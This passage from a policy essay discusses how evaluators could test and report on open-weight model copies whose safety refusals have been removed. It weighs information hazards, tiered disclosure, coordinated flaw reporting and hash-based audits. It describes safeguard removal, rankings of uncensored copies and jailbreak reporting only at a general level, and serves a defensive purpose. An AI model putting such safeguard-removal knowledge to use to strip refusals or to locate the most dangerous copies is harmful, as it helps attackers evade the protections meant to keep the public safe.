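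The work therefore divides fairly naturally between government and independent testers. A government institute, preferably with a foreign partner, would run the hacking and weapons tests and store the dangerous answers. An independent evaluator or a university group would run the ordinary skill tests and draw the sample of models, so that no government could choose only its rivals' models. Developers would supply the recommended settings for their original releases, and Hugging Face would supply download records, but neither would have a say in which copies the testers choose.

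## How could results be published without helping people remove safeguards?

Evaluators could publish a range for how much capability uncensored copies keep, by model family and size, and share the scores of individual copies only with organisations that can act on them. They would not publish harmful answers, removal settings or rankings of removal methods. However, outsiders can't fully check results they can't see. Withholding scores may also achieve less than it seems to, because volunteers already rank uncensored copies in public.

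### Three ways a true result can do harm

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes data hazards, where specific facts such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen create the risk, from attention hazards, where the risk comes from pointing out something already public. Pointing it out can help someone who wants to do harm because there are countless ways to do it, and they would otherwise have to search for one that works.

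A report on uncensored models could help readers find the most capable copy. Suppose a large model has 300 uncensored copies, of which 15 have kept nearly all its skill. Someone testing them in random order would need about 19 tries on average to find one of the 15. At $5,300 for each test of exploit-writing, a published table of results would save that person about $100,000. Most people would never run such tests and would choose by downloads or reputation instead, so the table would help them find a better model.

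Results could also give people who remove safeguards a score to optimise. Many of them now check for damage with first-token divergence, which Young found didn't predict lost skill. Suppose a publisher makes 40 variants of a model, and their retained skill is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. On average, choosing the variant with the best score on an accurate test would gain about 6.5 points over the average variant, while choosing by a signal unrelated to skill would gain nothing.

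Finally, a report could reveal which dangerous tasks a model can do. If it showed that uncensored copies of some model help reliably with one stage of an attack but fail at the next, a criminal would know when to use the model and when to look for help elsewhere.

Evaluators can check anything they might publish against these three risks:

| Contents | Points to the best copy? | Gives a score to optimise? | Reveals dangerous skills? | Safe to publish? |
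|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family average on ordinary tasks | No, if it covers enough copies | Hardly | No | Yes |
| Score per copy | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the tasks are dangerous | No |
| Comparison of removal methods | Indirectly | Yes | No | No |
| Sample answer to a harmful request | Possibly | No | Yes | No |

A family average needs to cover enough copies that no one can work out the result for any single copy. If it covers only two, the publisher of one can test that copy and find the other's result by subtraction. For example, if the average loss is 4 points and the publisher's own copy lost 1, the other lost 7. With 12 copies, the publisher learns only the average of the other 11. The average must also come from ordinary tasks, because even a family-wide figure for help with weapons would show what those models can do.

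A comparison of methods for removing safeguards could do harm for longer than a list of uncensored copies, since people could apply the best method to models that don't exist yet. Replacing the methods' names with letters helps only if specialists can't recognise them from the rest of the report. Withholding the comparison would hinder researchers who build tamper-resistant safeguards, because they need to test against the strongest attack. An institute could run that test for them and return the result.

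Researchers print sample answers so that readers can judge the marking, and samples from ordinary tasks serve that purpose with less risk. Even a wrong answer to a dangerous request can be risky to print, because a procedure that fails at its purpose can still be dangerous and may contain real steps that a reader could reuse. *Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026) tested a defence that makes altered models answer hazardous requests falsely. Of 1,408 decoy answers written for the study, 8.8 per cent were potentially more hazardous because of the changes made to them. In an audit of 448 answers that models produced, the figure was 6.9 per cent for defended models and 1.3 per cent for ordinary flawed answers from undefended ones.

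### A tiered scheme

The public report would state how many copies the evaluators tested, how they chose them, and how much skill the copies lost, and it would describe the tests in general terms. An entry might read: "Twelve uncensored copies of models with 20 to 40 billion parameters lost an average of 3 percentage points on hard reasoning (95 per cent interval 1 to 5). Individual losses ran from about 0 to 10 points." Rounding the ends of the range keeps publishers of uncensored models from using the best result as an exact target.

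For dangerous subjects, the public entry would be less detailed. It could state whether any tested version had passed a threshold the institute set in advance for a broad field such as biology. This still reveals some information, but a government that restricts a model or issues a warning has to give some public reason.

Each developer would receive the scores of copies made from its own models and could use those scores in training its next model. Hosting platforms would receive the scores of copies on their sites, and government institutes would receive all the scores. Limiting each recipient to the scores it can act on reduces the risk of leaks. If each person with access has an independent 1 per cent chance of leaking the scores in a year, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 10 per cent with ten people and 39 per cent with fifty.

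Chinese developers may be the hardest recipients to agree on. An American institute might refuse to send Z.ai a list of the most capable uncensored copies of GLM-5.3, even though Z.ai is best placed to strengthen that model's successor. A reasonable compromise would be to send a summary of which ordinary skills survived, without naming any copies.

The testing team would share harmful answers, the settings used to remove safeguards, and rankings of removal methods only with its auditors. A developer can learn that its safeguards failed, and how capable the model was afterwards, without receiving instructions for repeating the attack.

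If testers find malware in a copy, they should warn the public immediately so that users can delete it. They should not publicly name copies that are merely broken, because if an institute announced that it had tested twelve copies and named four as broken, readers would know that the other eight worked. Withholding the names would deprive legitimate users of useful information. For example, a security tester who unknowingly relies on a broken copy may miss flaws.

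Evaluators should begin with the narrower version because they can publish more later but can't take back a published score. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) similarly argues that developers need a tiered approach to releasing weights because publishing them creates permanent and widespread access.

Weak models need fewer precautions. Bostrom thinks the best response to an information hazard is often to proceed as though it didn't exist, because the benefits of information may far outweigh the harm. If a small model can't do anything dangerous even without refusals, an institute could publish the score of every copy. It should still withhold the comparison of removal methods, because those methods might work on larger models.

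### What evaluators have chosen to publish

FAR.AI published the harmful questions in *The Safety Gap Toolkit* but left out the answers "to avoid information hazards". This kept an answer key on weapons and cyberattacks from the public, but it meant the researchers had to measure compliance and accuracy on different questions. They suggest that others build private question sets and analyse them with the same public software.

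Publishing the questions carries some risk of drawing attention to the dangerous topics they list. But a language model wrote them, so anyone could produce a similar list.

CAISI kept its biology questions private, which protects them from misuse and keeps developers from training models on them. It also scored answers for detail instead of accuracy, so readers can't learn from the results whether a model's dangerous biology is right. CAISI doesn't explain that choice, which may have had more to do with the difficulty of marking accuracy than with safety.

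The drawback is that the most important result is missing, and outsiders can't judge whether the questions were any good. CAISI's check against Z.ai's published scores is good evidence that it ran the model properly, but it doesn't show that CAISI marked the biology answers well.

Tech Against Terrorism reported most of its pilot results as totals across all 27 models, and *Guardrails Under Test* names the three that ranked safest. The organization also published which kinds of request models tend to refuse and which they tend to answer. Developers can use that breakdown to fix gaps in their next models, but terrorists can also use it to decide what to ask the current ones. Publishing only a total for all kinds of request, and sending the breakdown to developers, would have avoided most of that risk.

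Young released much more, making 36 of the 46 altered models in the 2026 study (42 main ones and four controls) open to anyone. Another five require users to log in and share their contact details, but the system approves every request automatically, so it records who downloads a model without keeping anybody out. Young withheld the remaining five because the original model's licence may forbid redistribution, which protected Young legally but did little for public safety.

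Young also published the settings of every run and the automatic judges' verdict on each answer to a harmful prompt, but not the answers themselves. Outsiders can recalculate the refusal rates, but they can't check whether a judge classified an answer correctly without generating the answers again.

Young defends the release by arguing that other people had already published altered copies of nearly all the originals. That is a fair point about models of this size, but it doesn't show that the earlier copies were as good. Young released altered copies of three originals for which the study didn't measure how often other people's copies refuse. The argument also doesn't cover the five models that require a login, because they come from the one original for which Young found no earlier public copy.

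Young's better argument for releasing the weights is that other researchers need them to repeat the tests, because rebuilding a model from its recorded settings doesn't always reproduce it exactly. This justifies giving the weights to a second laboratory under controlled conditions, but open release also gives them to everyone else.

Academic norms allow very different choices about publication. In a checklist attached to their study, Agnihotri and colleagues answered no to a question about whether they had described safeguards for releasing risky models or data, explaining that the work was open-source and "we are not the police". By contrast, the *Fool's Gold* study aimed to make altered models less reliable without distributing any, and it stored generated text under access controls. Hossain and colleagues published the software behind *TamperBench* in the hope that other researchers would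 improve it, according to the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*. Without an agreed standard, what attackers can learn depends largely on the most permissive evaluator.

### Why waiting for a fix doesn't work

*Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (2024) describes the standard way of handling dangerous findings in software security, which is to report a flaw to the software's vendor and allow enough time for a fix before telling the public. The paper proposes a similar process for flaws in AI models.

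In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Shevlane and Dafoe explain why publishing a software flaw tends to help defenders more than attackers, at least once the vendor has had time to prepare. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers might well have found the flaw anyway.

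The waiting period isn't useful for an uncensored release. If an evaluator tells a developer about a highly capable copy and waits a month, the copy will be just as capable when the month ends. The developer can't change weights on other people's computers, and the people running them chose that version because it doesn't refuse.

Shevlane and Dafoe give a closer example from outside computing. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary one. The only complete remedy was to replace the locking system in every affected building, and locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible. A published list of the best uncensored copies would be worse in one respect, because nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded, whereas a landlord can replace the locks.

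The comparison with software works better for the targets of an attack than for the model, because Chrome's developers can patch Chrome but nobody can patch the copy of the model. When CAISI and the British institute assessed Kimi K3, NIST published a table showing in how many ExploitBench tasks each model had reached each stage of an exploit. The table details a dangerous skill, but it covers known flaws that already have patches, and defenders can use it to judge how quickly they need to install new patches. A similar table for biological weapons would be much harder to justify. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that some viruses are very difficult to vaccinate against, so publishing does much less to help defenders.

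Evaluators could delay publication until the uncensored copies are obsolete, rather than until a patch is available. Once an ordinary open-weight model that runs on the same hardware clearly outperforms every uncensored copy on the list, a ranking of the copies' general skills has little value to an attacker, and the institute could publish it for researchers. This wouldn't work for dangerous skills, because a copy that can help make a weapon can still do so after better models appear.

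Private reporting is still useful for models that developers haven't released yet. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper with 34 authors, recommends borrowing practices from software security. A summary of the paper lists standard flaw reports from evaluators and disclosure programmes at AI companies, which would coordinate responses to flaws that affect many systems. If the same weakness in safety training appeared in three model families, each developer could learn of it before its next release. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel (2025) call on developers to support outside researchers who look for such flaws.

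The existing channels for reporting dangerous jailbreaks to AI companies are poor. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* describes researchers who had to approach personal contacts at the companies because there was often no clear way to make a report. A testing programme would need a named contact at each developer, including those in China, before the first round.

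### How outsiders could check secret results

If nobody outside an institute can see its questions, answers or scores for individual copies, it could make serious mistakes without anyone noticing, or hide results that embarrass its government. Bostrom, who takes information hazards seriously, still warns that "secrecy breeds corruption" and that policies restricting information have often served special interests.

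In August, Representative Ro Khanna (2026) asked the US Commerce Department to justify the reported block on CAISI's publications and criticised CAISI for refusing to publish findings on content manipulation by Chinese AI. Whatever the reason for these decisions, an agency with broad discretion to withhold results could describe almost any awkward finding as hazardous.

An institute can limit its own discretion by announcing before each round which figures it will publish. If it promises a family average for each of three original models and publishes only two, readers can see that one is missing.

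A sealed test set would also prevent the institute from changing its questions or marking rules after seeing the scores. Before testing, the institute puts both in a file and publishes the file's cryptographic hash. An auditor later receives the file and computes its hash, which will match the published one only if the file hasn't changed.

The institute could seal its results in the same way, but it would need to add a long random string to the file before hashing it. A file that contains only a percentage to one decimal place has 1,001 possible contents, so an outsider could hash each one and find the match.

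The hash can't show that the questions were good or the marking fair, so the scheme also needs a second auditor with access to everything. The auditor would retest a random sample of copies with its own software. If a round covers 36 copies and the institute has badly misreported four, retesting nine gives the auditor a 70 per cent chance of including at least one of the four, and retesting 18 raises the chance to 95 per cent.

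The joint assessment of Kimi K3 by UK AISI and CAISI shows that two governments can cooperate on such work. It isn't a precedent for an audit, because the institutes published one assessment together and neither had the job of checking the other's work. An auditor has to be free to publish a disagreement. Two allied governments may also share an interest in how Chinese models look, so a university or an institute from a third country would be a more convincing auditor.

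Most of the ordinary skill tests need only enough secrecy to prevent cheating. If half the mathematics and programming questions are public, anyone can run them on the original releases and compare the results with the institute's. The public would then need to trust the institute and its auditor mainly on the dangerous subjects and the scores of individual copies.

### Does restraint matter when rankings already exist?

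Since the volunteer leaderboard is already public, an institute that withholds its scores may deprive researchers of useful data while hardly inconveniencing anyone else.

Shevlane and Dafoe describe a similar argument from 2019, when OpenAI initially withheld the full weights of its text generator GPT-2 over concerns about misuse. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that withholding the weights was futile. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ignore the fact that someone else will publish and ask which decision they would want the whole field to adopt. Otherwise ten evaluators could each publish because the other nine were going to, even if all ten preferred that nobody did.

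Their rule goes too far when the information is already public. If a leaderboard lists a copy as the most willing to answer, an institute that repeats this does little more than draw attention to it. But the leaderboard measures willingness and short-answer knowledge. An institute could measure whether a copy can write working exploits over hundreds of steps or give accurate answers about pathogens, and attackers would learn much more from a ranking based on those tests.

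Such a ranking would be most useful to people in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", who can apply a finding but couldn't have discovered it themselves. An example is somebody who can rent a server and load a model but can't build a week-long test of exploit-writing. A well-funded hacking group can run its own tests, and a complete beginner may be unable to run a large model. Limiting what is published is worthwhile if many people fall between these two, even though it won't stop the hacking group.

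An institute also has to be careful about how it withholds information. Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts at suppression often backfire, and cites *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Pressing Hugging Face to remove the volunteer leaderboard would probably advertise it, and announcing a secret list of the most dangerous copies would encourage people to look for it. The institute would do better to state its publication rules once, in dry language, and apply them to every round.
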